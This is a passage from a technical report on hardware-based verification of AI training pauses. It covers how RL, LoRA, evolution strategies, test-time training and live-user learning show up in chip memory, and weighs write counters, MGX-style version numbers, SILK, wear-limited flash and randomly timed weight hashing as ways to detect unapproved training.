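Rounding causes the difference. RL usually changes each weight very little. In an example from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, a typical change is about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.01 in the BF16 format has to move by about 0.00004 before it rounds to a different value, which takes about 13 such steps in the same direction. The master copy keeps the small changes until they add up to enough to change the BF16 value.

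Hu and colleagues use this to send only the changed weights and their positions. For a model with 671 billion weights, they estimate that this cuts each synchronization from 1,342 gigabytes to 31. The generating chips then write only the changed values, so a monitor that counts bytes would record much less writing. HBM writes would fall by less than network traffic, because memory writes whole blocks. If a block holds 32 weights and 0.6 percent of weights change at random, about 18 percent of blocks contain at least one change.

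The changes were spread across the model, and more than 94 percent of its weight matrices had at least one. A verifier who compared ten randomly chosen weights would usually find no difference, but one who compared a thousand would almost certainly find some.

### How few chips need to compute gradients

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that the gradient work in RL could fit on about 5 percent of a developer's chips, because so much of RL is generation. Published runs used a larger share of their chips for training, though the share varies a lot. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, eight machines trained the 32-billion-weight version while 20 generated its rollouts.

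| Model | Training | Generating | Share that trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with PipelineRL | 80 GPUs | 48 GPUs | 63% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8 machines | 20 machines | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 1 machine | 3 machines | 25% |
| Beam | up to 1,920 GPUs | up to 8,576 GPUs | 18% |

But these shares overstate how much gradient work there is. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, found that the training machines were idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for rollouts. If that holds for the 32-billion-weight model, its eight training machines did the work of about two. *Olmo 3* puts generation at about five times the compute of training for this model and 14 times for the 7-billion-weight version. Gradient work was therefore about 17 percent of the total for the larger model and 7 percent for the smaller one, so 5 percent is plausible for RL with long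 rollouts. Pretraining has no comparable generation phase, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

A verifier who looks for optimizer steps will therefore never find one on most chips in an RL run. But the new weights still have to reach all of those chips, so a monitor that checks for changed weights could detect the run on any generating chip. The chips may hold different versions at a given moment. Beam's servers adopted updates at different times, and by the time the training chips used a token, the weights were on average five versions newer than the ones that had produced it.

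The training chips can be harder to interpret than the generating ones. Yao and He's single training machine didn't have enough HBM to hold everything training required, so they kept the parameters and optimizer state in ordinary memory and copied weights to the GPUs as each layer needed them. The GPUs' HBM received the same weights repeatedly within one step, while the weights were updated in ordinary memory once every 22 minutes. Heim and colleagues' claim that training must modify weights in the chip's memory to run fast is therefore too strong for some practical systems, at least at this scale.

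An agreement to pause training would almost certainly be meant to cover RL. Senghaas and colleagues call RL the dominant way to improve models after pretraining, and Beam's run was large. An agreement that instead limited compute would have to specify whether generation counts. For Olmo 3 32B, counting only the gradient work would leave out about five-sixths of the compute.

### Low-rank adapters

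With LoRA, developers train far fewer weights. To a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, such as 16. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d+k)$ weights instead of $dk$. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, rank 16 means 262,000 trained weights instead of 67 million.

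Llama 3 70B has seven large matrices in each of its 80 layers. Rank-16 adapters on all of them come to

$$80 \times 16 \times 161{,}792 \approx 207 \text{ million weights}$$

where 161,792 is the sum of $d+k$ over the seven matrices. That is 0.3 percent of the model. With Adam and 14 bytes written per trained weight, one step writes 2.9 gigabytes across all the chips, compared with about 990 for training the full model. Rank-8 adapters on only the query and value matrices would have 16 million weights, or 0.02 percent.

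The chip overwrites the adapter at every optimizer step, as often as it would overwrite the full model with the same batch size and speed, but less memory changes each time.

Cutting the share of weights being trained by a factor of several hundred hardly changes the read-write ratio, because the chip still needs activations and has to carry the error back through the frozen layers. In the estimate for V3, leaving out the weight gradients and the optimizer would raise the ratio from 2, the figure for ordinary training, to about 2.4.

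Serving systems write adapters too. An operator can keep one copy of the main model on a chip and a separate adapter for each customer, loading each adapter when a request needs it. The 207-million-weight adapter takes up 414 megabytes at two bytes per weight. It would load in 17 milliseconds at 24 gigabytes per second, which is about the speed at which JointServe loads models from ordinary memory. A busy server could therefore overwrite an adapter slot several times a second, more often than most training runs update their adapters. As with Aegaeon's model switching, though, the server would repeatedly reload the same values, and the chip would hold no gradients or optimizer state for them.

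Some developers add $BA$ to $W$ after training and serve the result as an ordinary model. The chip then writes the whole matrix once, and afterward nothing in memory shows that the changes came from an adapter.

Combining LoRA with RL can greatly improve a model in a short time. LMSYS (2026) did this with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, alternating training and generation on the same GPUs. Over 12 hours, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. Synchronization is also easier in such runs because only the adapter has to move. The adapter's weights show the rounding effect less, and Hu and colleagues send the whole adapter each time because nearly every value in it changes.

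A ban on building new frontier models could reasonably exempt a company that adapts an existing model to its own documents, but a rule meant to stop models from becoming more capable would have to cover work like the K3 run. A limit on the number of trained weights would be a poor way to distinguish these two kinds of training, since both may train well under 1 percent of the model's weights.

### Evolution strategies

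The methods described so far all need a backward pass at some point. Evolution strategies replace it with trial and error. The program makes many slightly altered versions of the model, measures how well each one does, and moves the weights toward the alterations that worked best. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters this way, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

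*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r_n\,\epsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise with one number per weight, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. To test version $n$, the program adds $\sigma\epsilon_n$ to the weights, where $\sigma$ is a small constant, and runs the altered model on some tasks. The normalized score $\hat r_n$ is positive for versions that did better than average and negative for the rest, so the update adds the noise used in the better versions and subtracts the noise used in the others.

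Each trial is an ordinary forward pass or a generated answer. The chip stores no activations for a backward pass, no gradient buffer and, in this basic form, no optimizer state. The weights still change once per round. The number of other weight writes depends on how the program adds the noise. If it changes the weights in place and restores them after each trial, a round with 30 versions overwrites every weight 60 times before the real update, which is the only lasting change.

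Low-rank noise makes these temporary writes unnecessary. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each matrix from two thin random matrices, much as LoRA builds an adapter:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-one noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip can also run an altered version without changing $W$, because

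$$(W+\sigma E)\,x = Wx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\,A\left(B^{\top}x\right)$$

EGGROLL computes $Wx$ with the original weights and adds a small correction. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that EGGROLL doesn't need to keep the noise in memory either, because it can regenerate the same random numbers when needed.

The combined update adds up the noise from every version, so unlike a LoRA adapter, it is not restricted to low rank. With rank-one noise and at least 4,096 versions, it can change a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in every direction. The program writes this update into the main weights at the end of each round, which takes 28 gigabytes of writes for a model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each. The write interval is the time it takes to test all the versions.

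The read-write ratio would be close to useless here, because between updates the chip does the same work as one that only serves the model. The clearest sign of training in memory is the periodic overwrite of the whole model. It would be visible on every chip that holds a copy, since all of them need the new weights for the next round.

Evolution strategies remain much less common than RL, but they are improving. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that under a simplified model, rank-one noise makes the estimate only about 0.1 percent more variable than full noise does for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also introduced a variant of EGGROLL that tests each noise sample once instead of twice with opposite signs. In the same amount of time, the variant did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and significantly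 worse in none. With the same number of noise samples, it would roughly halve each round's length and therefore the write interval.

This method permanently changes all the weights to make the model better, so a rule meant to stop models from improving would have to cover it. A rule that defined training as computing gradients or running a backward pass would miss it, and a compute estimate based on $6NBS$ would be wrong because that formula assumes a backward pass.

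### Test-time training

A model can also learn while it is answering a request. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that treats a long prompt as training data. As it reads, it trains to predict the next token and updates some of its weights, compressing what it has read into them. An ordinary model would keep this information in a KV cache. During the model's original training, developers choose starting weights that let it learn quickly from the prompt.

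The time the method takes to produce each token doesn't grow with prompt length. With a 128,000-token context on an H100, it was 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention, and its advantage in prediction error stayed the same at longer contexts.

For a memory monitor, this is training in almost every respect, because the chip runs a backward pass, computes gradients and overwrites weights repeatedly. If the model took one step per thousand tokens, a 128,000-token prompt would cause 128 overwrites, probably within seconds or minutes. Because the changed weights hold one user's text, a server would need a separate copy of those weights for each user.

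If the server discards the changed weights at the end of the request, the next user starts from the same model as before. The changed weights then serve as working memory, and a rule against building more capable models would probably not be meant to cover them. A rule that defines training as any change to any weight would still ban this method. A verifier could allow it by checking that the weights return to their original values between requests, but would have to treat an operator differently for keeping the changes. Learning that accumulates from one request to the next is called continual learning, and there would be much more reason for a rule on training to cover it.

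### Learning from live users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already trains its coding model, Composer, on how customers respond to it, although the model doesn't change in the middle of a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor serves one version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it and turns their reactions into scores. It then updates all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours.

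This is RL on real use by paying customers instead of simulated tasks. In a comparison run with users, the new versions of Composer 1.5 made edits that were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor used the same approach earlier for Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and reports a shorter cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for deploying a version and collecting the data for the next training step.

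The weights on the chips that serve Composer may change up to about five times a day. That is within the range Legtchenko and colleagues consider normal for replacing a model, so the write interval alone wouldn't raise suspicion. The read-write ratio wouldn't either, because the chips are serving customers. The evidence of learning is that each set of weights is new and differs only slightly from the last.

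A pause on new training runs would be hard to reconcile with this cycle, even though no single update is large. Under inference-only verification, every new version of Composer would need permission before it reached users. Either Cursor would have to stop updating the model, or the verifier would have to approve a new version several times a day.

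## Counting writes in the memory controller: MGX and protected memory

A verifier who approves new versions of a model also needs to detect versions that nobody submitted. The memory controller is an obvious place to look, because every weight written to HBM passes through it.

### What a controller sees

Each command to the memory contains a physical address and an instruction to read or write. Nothing in it identifies the data as a weight, a gradient or part of a KV cache. The program tracks which data is which by virtual address, but the chip translates virtual addresses into physical ones before the controller receives them.

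The controller also doesn't count writes that never leave the on-chip cache. This hardly matters for V3, whose chips each rewrote 6.8 gigabytes of working weights per step, but it could matter for a small adapter. An adapter with 16 million weights takes up 32 megabytes, so parts of it might stay in a 50-megabyte cache through several updates if other data don't displace them.

A GPU spreads neighboring addresses across many memory channels so the channels can work in parallel. Atassi, Zilberman and Awad simulated an NVIDIA A100 with 40 channels in *Hardware-Managed Heterogeneous High-Bandwidth Memory and Flash in LLM Inference Systems*. A monitor on one of those channels would see about a fortieth of any large matrix. That would be enough to time the updates, because an optimizer step rewrites every part of the matrix, but reassembling the matrix would require the chip's address map.

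Software can also reassign memory at any time, so addresses that hold weights in the morning may hold a KV cache in the afternoon. An operator could deliberately write each new version of the weights to a different location. With ten locations in rotation, V3's training would overwrite each one every 200 seconds instead of every 20, although each chip would need 68 gigabytes for the ten copies.

The pattern of reads and writes could help a verifier guess where the weights are. By the earlier estimate, a V3 chip read 820 gigabytes of weights per step and rewrote 6.8, or about 120 reads per overwrite. It read its gradient totals only once per write. But a served model's weights also get many reads per write, so finding the weights doesn't by itself show whether the model is being trained.

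### Totals, regions and blocked writes

A total count of writes is the simplest to build, but it is useful only for calculating the read-write ratio.

A separate count for each region of memory is more informative, but the memory needed for the counters depends on the size of the regions. With an eight-byte counter for every 2 MiB, an H200 would need about 67,000 counters, or half a megabyte. With a seven-byte counter for every 64-byte block, it would need 15 gigabytes, more than a tenth of the chip's HBM. Larger regions need fewer counters but are easier to exploit, because an operator can mix weights with activations in the same region, making weight writes harder to distinguish.

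The controller could instead block writes to the weights after the model has loaded. *Border Control*, a hardware design that keeps accelerators from making improper memory accesses, enforces such permissions using only 0.006 percent of the system's memory per accelerator. But it enforces whatever permissions the page table contains, and the operator's software sets these on an ordinary server, so a verifier would need control of those permissions.

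The operator could still copy the protected weights to a writable area and train the copy. The chip can't block all multiplication by data from writable memory, because attention multiplies by the KV cache, which has to be writable. Blocking writes to the protected weights would also stop a server from switching models or moving experts, unless the verifier allowed exceptions.

### Version numbers against replayed data

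Some secure chip designs already keep a number that changes when the weights do. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) designed *MGX* to protect a user's data and model on a machine the user doesn't control. They trust the accelerator but not the memory outside it, which an attacker might read or alter.

MGX encrypts each block of data before writing it to memory. If $P$ is the original data, $a$ its address and $v$ a version number, the encrypted block is

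$$C = P \oplus \mathrm{AES}_{K}(a \,\|\, v)$$

Here AES is a standard cipher, $K$ is a secret key, $\|$ joins two numbers end to end, and $\oplus$ combines two bit strings so that repeating the operation recovers the data. The chip also computes an authentication code, a keyed fingerprint of $C$, $a$ and $v$, and stores it with the data. An attacker without the keys can't make a valid code for altered data.

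But an attacker could copy a block and its valid code, then put both back after the chip has written something newer. This is called a replay attack. The version number prevents it because the chip checks the code with the current number, and the old block fails that check.

The chip therefore needs the right number for every block it reads. Conventional designs store the numbers in the same untrusted memory, so an attacker could replay those too. To prevent this, they protect the numbers with a tree of further codes and keep its root on the chip. Intel's SGX, a system of this kind for ordinary processors, uses a 56-bit number for each 64-byte block, which adds 11 percent to storage. In simulations by Hua and colleagues, conventional protection increased memory traffic by an average of 36 percent for inference and 40 percent for training.

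MGX avoids most of this by exploiting how regular neural networks are. A program running on a control processor inside the accelerator knows when it writes each kind of data, so it can work out the version numbers instead of looking them up. A 127-layer network needs only one kilobyte of numbers on the chip. All the weights can share a single number:

1. The program loads the model and has the chip encrypt every weight with version $n$.
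2. During inference, the chip reads the weights with version $n$ each time. It writes none of them, so the number has to stay the same. With any other number, the codes wouldn't match and the data would decrypt to nonsense.
3. During training, the forward and backward passes also read the weights with version $n$.
4. The optimizer step writes the new weights with version $n+1$, and the next step reads them with that number. The old copies no longer pass the check.

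Activations have separate version numbers, which keep rising in both inference and training. If V3 had been trained on such chips, the version number for its weights would have risen by about 243,000.

The weights can share one number only if the chip rewrites them all together. With LoRA, the program would need one number for the frozen weights and another for the adapter. The sparse synchronization that Hu and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning would be harder to accommodate, because it writes only the scattered weights that have changed. The chip would have to rewrite the unchanged weights too, or keep many more numbers.

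### What MGX cost in simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated a large accelerator modeled on Google's first TPU and a small one for phones. They tested five networks, including the language model BERT, for both inference and training, and a sixth for inference only. The table gives the average increase in memory traffic on the large accelerator.

| Workload | Conventional protection | MGX |
|---|---|---|
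| Inference | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| Training | 37.8% | 2.7% |

Across both accelerators, MGX slowed inference by 3.2 percent and training by 4.7 percent. Conventional protection slowed the same networks by 28 percent on average. MGX also uses one authentication code for every 512 bytes instead of every 64, but most of the improvement came from the version numbers. Inference slowed by 8 percent with the version numbers alone and by 16 percent with the larger blocks alone.

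These results are encouraging, but the simulator had no operation for updating weights, so Hua and colleagues' simulation left out the event a verifier would want to count. The omission probably affects the average slowdown very little. The accelerators also used ordinary memory instead of HBM, and the networks were far smaller than V3.

### From a version number to a signed counter

MGX has some of the parts a verifier would need to count updates using the weight number, though Hua and colleagues don't consider this use. Each accelerator has a private key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign statements about its firmware and the program it is running. The accelerator could include the weight number in such a statement. Publishing the number wouldn't weaken the encryption, because MGX's security requires only that nobody can alter it.

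A verifier could not rely on the number, because the program generates it. MGX trusts the user's program and protects it from everyone else, whereas a verifier would be checking the user. A dishonest program could write new weights with the old number, and the chip would still decrypt them correctly because it would use the same number to read them. Reusing the number would expose the weights to someone tapping the memory, who could compare the two encrypted versions or replay the older one, but an operator hiding a training run has little reason to worry about such attacks inside its own data center. *SoftVN* (2022), which extends existing memory protection for processors, also lets software supply the numbers and would have the same weakness.

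A verifier could insist on approving the program, since the accelerator signs a hash of it. But the verifier could then reject any program that contains an optimizer step, and the counter would become a backup check. Without program approval, the hardware would have to generate the number, or block any write whose number was no higher than the last one. It would then have to keep the last number for every region, which brings back the storage overhead of region counters.

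The count would start again with each new MGX session, because a new session clears the accelerator's internal state and creates new keys. An operator could copy the weights out after each optimizer step, open a new session and load them as if they were a new model. A V3 chip would have to move about 9.4 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state each way. At the 24 gigabytes per second that JointServe achieved, the two transfers would take 0.8 seconds in total out of a 20-second step, plus the time to start the session. To catch this, the chip would need a count of sessions that survives restarts and that the operator can't reset. At one session per V3 step, that count would rise by 4,320 a day.

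The signed report would also have to include a random number chosen by the verifier. Otherwise, the operator could replay an old report with a lower count.

Even a truthfully reported count would leave out a good deal. In the first version of the design, *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a single register rises both when the accelerator loads a model and when training updates the weights, so the count can't distinguish an optimizer step from a server switching between two existing models. The count also depends on how the program labels its data. MGX gives weights, activations and gradients separate kinds of version number, and an operator could hide weight updates by storing weights as activations, whose numbers are supposed to change constantly. Weights updated in the server's ordinary memory, as in Yao and He's training system, would appear on the GPU only as repeated loads.

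A high count is thus weak evidence of training. A count that hasn't changed for a month would be much more useful. If the hardware enforced the count and the count covered all the weights the chip was using, an unchanged count would rule out ordinary training, evolution strategies and the weight transfers of reinforcement learning on that chip.

### Checking the weights as the chip reads them

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that lets a chip reject altered weights without counting anything. It protects language models that store each weight in four or eight bits. Chips often check a model when they load it, but that check misses any changes someone makes to the weights in memory afterward.

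SILK stores its checks inside the weights. Before deployment, a trusted program divides the compressed model into small units, typically 256 bytes each, and flips the last bits of some weights so that every unit contains a 36-bit check made with a secret key. It picks the flips that do the least damage and adjusts later weights to compensate. Each check also depends on earlier units, so an attacker can't reorder the units.

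When the chip reads the weights, a guard circuit recalculates the checks. The chip may start computing with a unit once that unit and the next one have passed. No results leave the chip until a longer code for the whole segment also matches, and if a check fails, the chip discards the results. In Qi and colleagues' tampering tests, altered weights never produced output.

Reading all the weights of a model with half a billion parameters took 0.41 percent longer with SILK and 1.95 percent longer with a conventional scheme of similar strength. The checks raised the models' average perplexity by less than 0.4 percent. However, the guard and its buffers took up space equal to a quarter of the small test accelerator, which read 4 to 16 bytes per clock cycle, while an H100 reads well over a thousand.

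For verification, this approach has an advantage over counting. If the verifier held the keys and added the checks, a server could switch models or move experts any number of times and the approved weights would still pass. Newly trained weights would fail until the verifier's program added checks to them.

SILK has a gap similar to the one in MGX's labels. The chip adds checks to its own activations and KV cache as it writes them, so an operator might store trained weights as if they were activations or KV cache. SILK also relies on trusted descriptions of what each memory region contains, and the verifier would have to control those too. Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, which a state with full control of its data centers could attempt. They also don't trust the memory controller, so they put the guard between it and the accelerator. A verifier placing a write counter would likewise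 have to decide which parts of the chip to trust.

### What current chips encrypt

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is the closest thing to MGX on the market. It keeps a cloud company from reading its customers' data and encrypts transfers between the server's processor and the GPU. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the mode doesn't encrypt the HBM. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights are stored there unencrypted and the chip controls which code may read the memory.

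Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts its HBM. *CloakLM* describes the HBM as still unencrypted and argues that encrypting it would slow every memory access too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption among the B100's improvements, although no cloud company offered the chip in confidential mode at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. NVIDIA's clearest statement is about a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, which uses graphics memory instead of HBM. According to NVIDIA's release notes, that card encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory.

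NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin system protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That protection could mean either encryption or access control.

A verifier wouldn't learn much about whether a chip counts writes from settling this, because a chip can encrypt memory using the address alone, without keeping version numbers, though this gives weaker protection against replay. NVIDIA has less need for version numbers than Hua and colleagues did, since HBM sits in the same package as the processor and is harder to tamper with than separate memory chips. No commercial AI chip appears to offer a signed count of writes to each memory region.

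Adding a counter to future chips would also mean trusting the chips' security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that on-chip methods give the most direct view of a chip's work but face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". One challenge is that manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, so a mistake in the counter could remain exploitable for as long as the chips are in use.

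### Memory that wears out

Memory that tolerates few rewrites might limit training without a counter for writes. Engineers, including the makers of Managed-Retention Memory, are already designing such memory for commercial reasons. In their slides *3D Long-Term Memories (LtRAMs) for Model-Resident Inference Architectures*, Dayo, Drewes and colleagues (2026) propose storing weights and KV caches in dense memory that is efficient to read. In return, they would accept writes that are slower, use more energy and are limited in number.

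One candidate is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives beside the processor. Atassi and colleagues expect 512 to 1,024 GiB per stack, about 16 times as much as HBM, with similar bandwidth. A read takes about a thousand times longer to begin than with HBM, and a write can take hundreds of microseconds. They left writes out of their study because inference does so few.

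Flash cells also wear out. Endurance figures for high-bandwidth flash don't seem to be public, but manufacturers generally rate ordinary flash for between 1,000 and 100,000 rewrites. Cells that store a single bit have the highest ratings. V3's pretraining overwrote each weight about 243,000 times. If the weights always went to the same cells, flash rated for 3,000 rewrites would reach its rated limit after 17 hours, and flash rated for 100,000 would reach it after 23 days of the 54-day run.

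Spare capacity weakens this limit considerably. Each V3 chip wrote 9.4 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state per step, so a 1,024 GiB stack has room for 117 copies. By rotating through them, the chip could complete about 350,000 steps with flash rated for only 3,000 rewrites. Slow writes wouldn't prevent this. In the design by Atassi and colleagues, the flash has 512 banks with 16 KiB pages. If all the banks could write at once, each taking 200 microseconds per page, writing 9.4 gigabytes would take about a quarter of a second, not counting erasing old data.

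The operator might not need to write to the flash at all, because Atassi and colleagues' design also has 64 GiB of HBM. They added it after finding that flash alone left the GPU waiting for data. The chip copies the next layer's experts from flash to HBM while it computes the current layer, which made it 2.79 times as fast, on average, as with flash alone. A V3 chip's working weights, optimizer state and gradient totals come to about 23 gigabytes, which would fit in that HBM and leave about 45 gigabytes for activations. Cutting the HBM would make training harder, but it would also hurt serving by leaving less room for the KV cache.

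Like other systems that move experts, the combined design would keep writing weights to HBM even while the model stayed the same, so a verifier would also have to count writes to the flash.

### Chips built only for inference

A manufacturer could go further and build the weights into the chip's circuits. No optimizer could change them, and the operator would have to replace the hardware to serve a new model. The chip would probably still need writable memory for the KV cache. If it also accepted adapters, it could run a LoRA-trained model, and perhaps help train one.

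Most chips that companies sell for inference are less restrictive. Scher and Thiergart list Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as examples, and doubt that such specialization would convince a verifier. Operators could probably repurpose many of these chips for training without much effort, as a blog post showed for Inferentia. To be credible evidence that no large training run was under way, the chips would have to be especially inefficient at training. Scher and Thiergart think some existing chips may already qualify because those chips can't easily reorder their operations, but a state might work hard to get around that limit. They rate the idea's feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years to develop.

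They are also cautious about turning existing chips into inference-only ones through new firmware and operating licenses. Doing so would probably require security features that manufacturers have to add when they make the chip, and it may be hard to design restrictions that a determined state can't get around.

Even if its backward pass were made slow, an inference-only chip with ordinary writable memory could still run evolution strategies or generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Both require repeatedly loading new weights onto the chip, so limiting those writes would restrict them more than removing support for gradients would.

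## Fingerprinting the weights held in memory

A verifier can also look for new weights without observing any writes, by periodically checking whether the memory still holds the old ones. The natural tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* has the most detailed proposal for hashing weights on AI chips, although it was meant to check that large training runs followed agreed rules, not to detect training on chips meant for serving.

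### Snapshots at random times

In this scheme, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) takes occasional snapshots of the weights:

1. At every clock cycle, there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work.
2. The chip copies its share of the weights to long-term storage, which the operator controls.
3. The firmware hashes the same region of memory. It stores the hash on the chip, where only firmware can write, or sends a signed copy to a server the verifier trusts and waits for a reply before letting the chip continue.
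4. An inspector later reads the hash and asks the operator for the stored weights. No other weights would produce the same hash, so the operator can't hand over different ones.

The snapshots have to come at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in approved weights just before each one. Suppose the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the chip hashes them every hour on the hour. At the 24 gigabytes per second that JointServe achieved, moving the trained weights out, loading the approved ones and later bringing the trained ones back would take about 10 seconds, so the operator could train for more than 99 percent of the time and still pass every check.

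If checks happen at random times, an operator who keeps trained weights in that region for a tenth of the time has a one in ten chance of being caught at each check. The chance of passing 44 checks, which take less than two days at an average of one an hour, is about 1 percent. The chip has to freeze immediately at each check, because even a few seconds' warning would let the operator swap the weights. Shavit considered having a central server decide when to take snapshots, but the operator might then change the weights before passing on the server's signal.

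### How many chips to inspect

If the hashes stay on the chips, inspectors have to visit some of them. Shavit calculated how many chips, $s$, they must sample every $T_m$ days to catch a forbidden training run with probability $p$. The answer depends on $q$, the chance that a randomly chosen chip has saved a snapshot from the run since the last inspection:

$$q = \frac{n}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right) \qquad\qquad s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

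Here $n$ is the number of chips in the run and $C$ is the number the operator owns. A run of $H$ operations over $T$ days needs $n = H/(aT)$ chips if one chip can do $a$ operations a day. Each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, so $1-e^{-fT_m}$ is the chance that it takes at least one between inspections. The factor $T_m/T$ lowers the number because inspectors get several opportunities to catch a long run.

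Shavit gives the example of a hypothetical language model with 280 billion weights that needs $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about three times as many as V3's pretraining. At peak speed, 314 H100s could train it in a year. Shavit assumed one snapshot every ten days, monthly inspections and a 90 percent chance of detection. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, the run uses 0.31 percent of them, and 95 percent of the chips in the run take a snapshot in any given month. Inspectors would need to sample 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month. If the operator owns 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample 7 a year, and if it owns 10 million, about 77,000.

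Taking snapshots hourly would only reduce the number of inspections from 771 to about 732, because nearly every chip in a long run already has a snapshot for inspectors to find. More frequent snapshots are useful for catching short runs. In 12 hours, the time LMSYS spent improving Kimi K3, a chip that takes one snapshot every ten days has only a 5 percent chance of taking one.

The formula assumes that the agreement allows training up to some limit, so snapshots from the permitted part of a run aren't evidence of a violation. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Under a ban on all training, any weights the operator can't account for would be evidence of a violation, starting with the first update.

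### Have the weights changed?

Shavit's hashes tie a chip to a declared training run. For every snapshot, the operator must supply a transcript of the run that produced it, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. The verifier reruns some segments and checks that the resulting weights roughly match those in the transcript. The match is only approximate because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic make repeated runs diverge. Shavit left open how to make a false transcript reliably hard to construct.

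If an agreement allows only serving, the verifier can avoid that problem by hashing the same region of memory twice to check whether the weights changed. Weights that nobody writes to stay identical bit for bit, so the two hashes should match exactly, and the verifier doesn't have to rerun anything.

This check depends on the net change in the weights, not on how often the chip writes them, so an operator gains very little by writing less often. With V3's 20-second steps, about 180 updates fall between hourly hashes. If the operator used larger batches and updated the weights every ten minutes, six updates would fall between hashes, and the hashes would still differ. With one update every six hours, five out of six comparisons would match, but the sixth would show the change.

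Hashes are also unaffected by most of the harmless writes that make a write counter misleading, such as reloading the same model or moving its weights away and back. Because the hash is computed from the weight values, the operator can't hide an update by reusing a version number, as a dishonest program could with MGX.

Even the very sparse updates that Hu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning would change a hash of the whole region.

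### Finding the weights and recognizing new versions

The firmware has to know which memory to hash. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe software they built to hash models directly in GPU memory. They explain that the weights are awkward to locate because PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, keeps each block of weights in one piece but may scatter the blocks across memory. Their software finds the blocks using PyTorch's own list of the model's layers. Firmware would not normally have that list, and a dishonest operator could supply a false one.

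Shavit suggests two remedies. The chip could record which memory regions the operator says hold the weights, along with a copy of the running program, so that the verifier can later check the claim against the program. Or the firmware could block any program from running until a server trusted by the verifier has checked where the program stores its weights and signed the program.

For a served model, it may be easier for a verifier who has the approved weights to divide them into small blocks, hash each block, and have the firmware search the chip's memory for matches. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the size Gan and Ghodsi use, an 80-gigabyte model has about 10 million hashes, which take up 0.3 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. The firmware would need to allow for blocks that start at different addresses, but the check would not rely on the operator's description of the memory.

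Operators also have legitimate reasons to change what is in memory, so the verifier needs a list of approved models, not just the last hash. Alibaba Cloud's Aegaeon system switches among several models on one GPU, and each would need an entry. For servers that move experts in and out of memory, the verifier would need a separate hash for each expert. A model's hashes also change if the operator stores it in a different number format or divides it differently among chips, so the verifier would need hashes for every permitted arrangement.

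A lattice hash, which Gan and Ghodsi also implemented, could make this easier. The program hashes each block along with its position and adds up the results. If every chip holds whole blocks and numbers them consistently, the sums from eight chips can be added to give the hash of the complete model. This wouldn't work for arrangements that split blocks between chips.

New versions are harder to handle. Each version that Cursor deploys, for example, would have a hash the verifier had never seen, and the hash can't show whether the change came from a small correction or months of training.

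Memory faults would cause false alarms, since a single flipped bit changes the hash, just as training does. Shavit's stored copies would help by showing how many weights differ from the approved model. A fault is the likely cause if one weight out of 40 billion differs, but almost certainly not if 200 million do.

### The cost of a hash

An H200 can read its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading all 141 gigabytes takes at least

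$$\frac{141 \text{ GB}}{4{,}800 \text{ GB/s}} \approx 29 \text{ milliseconds}$$

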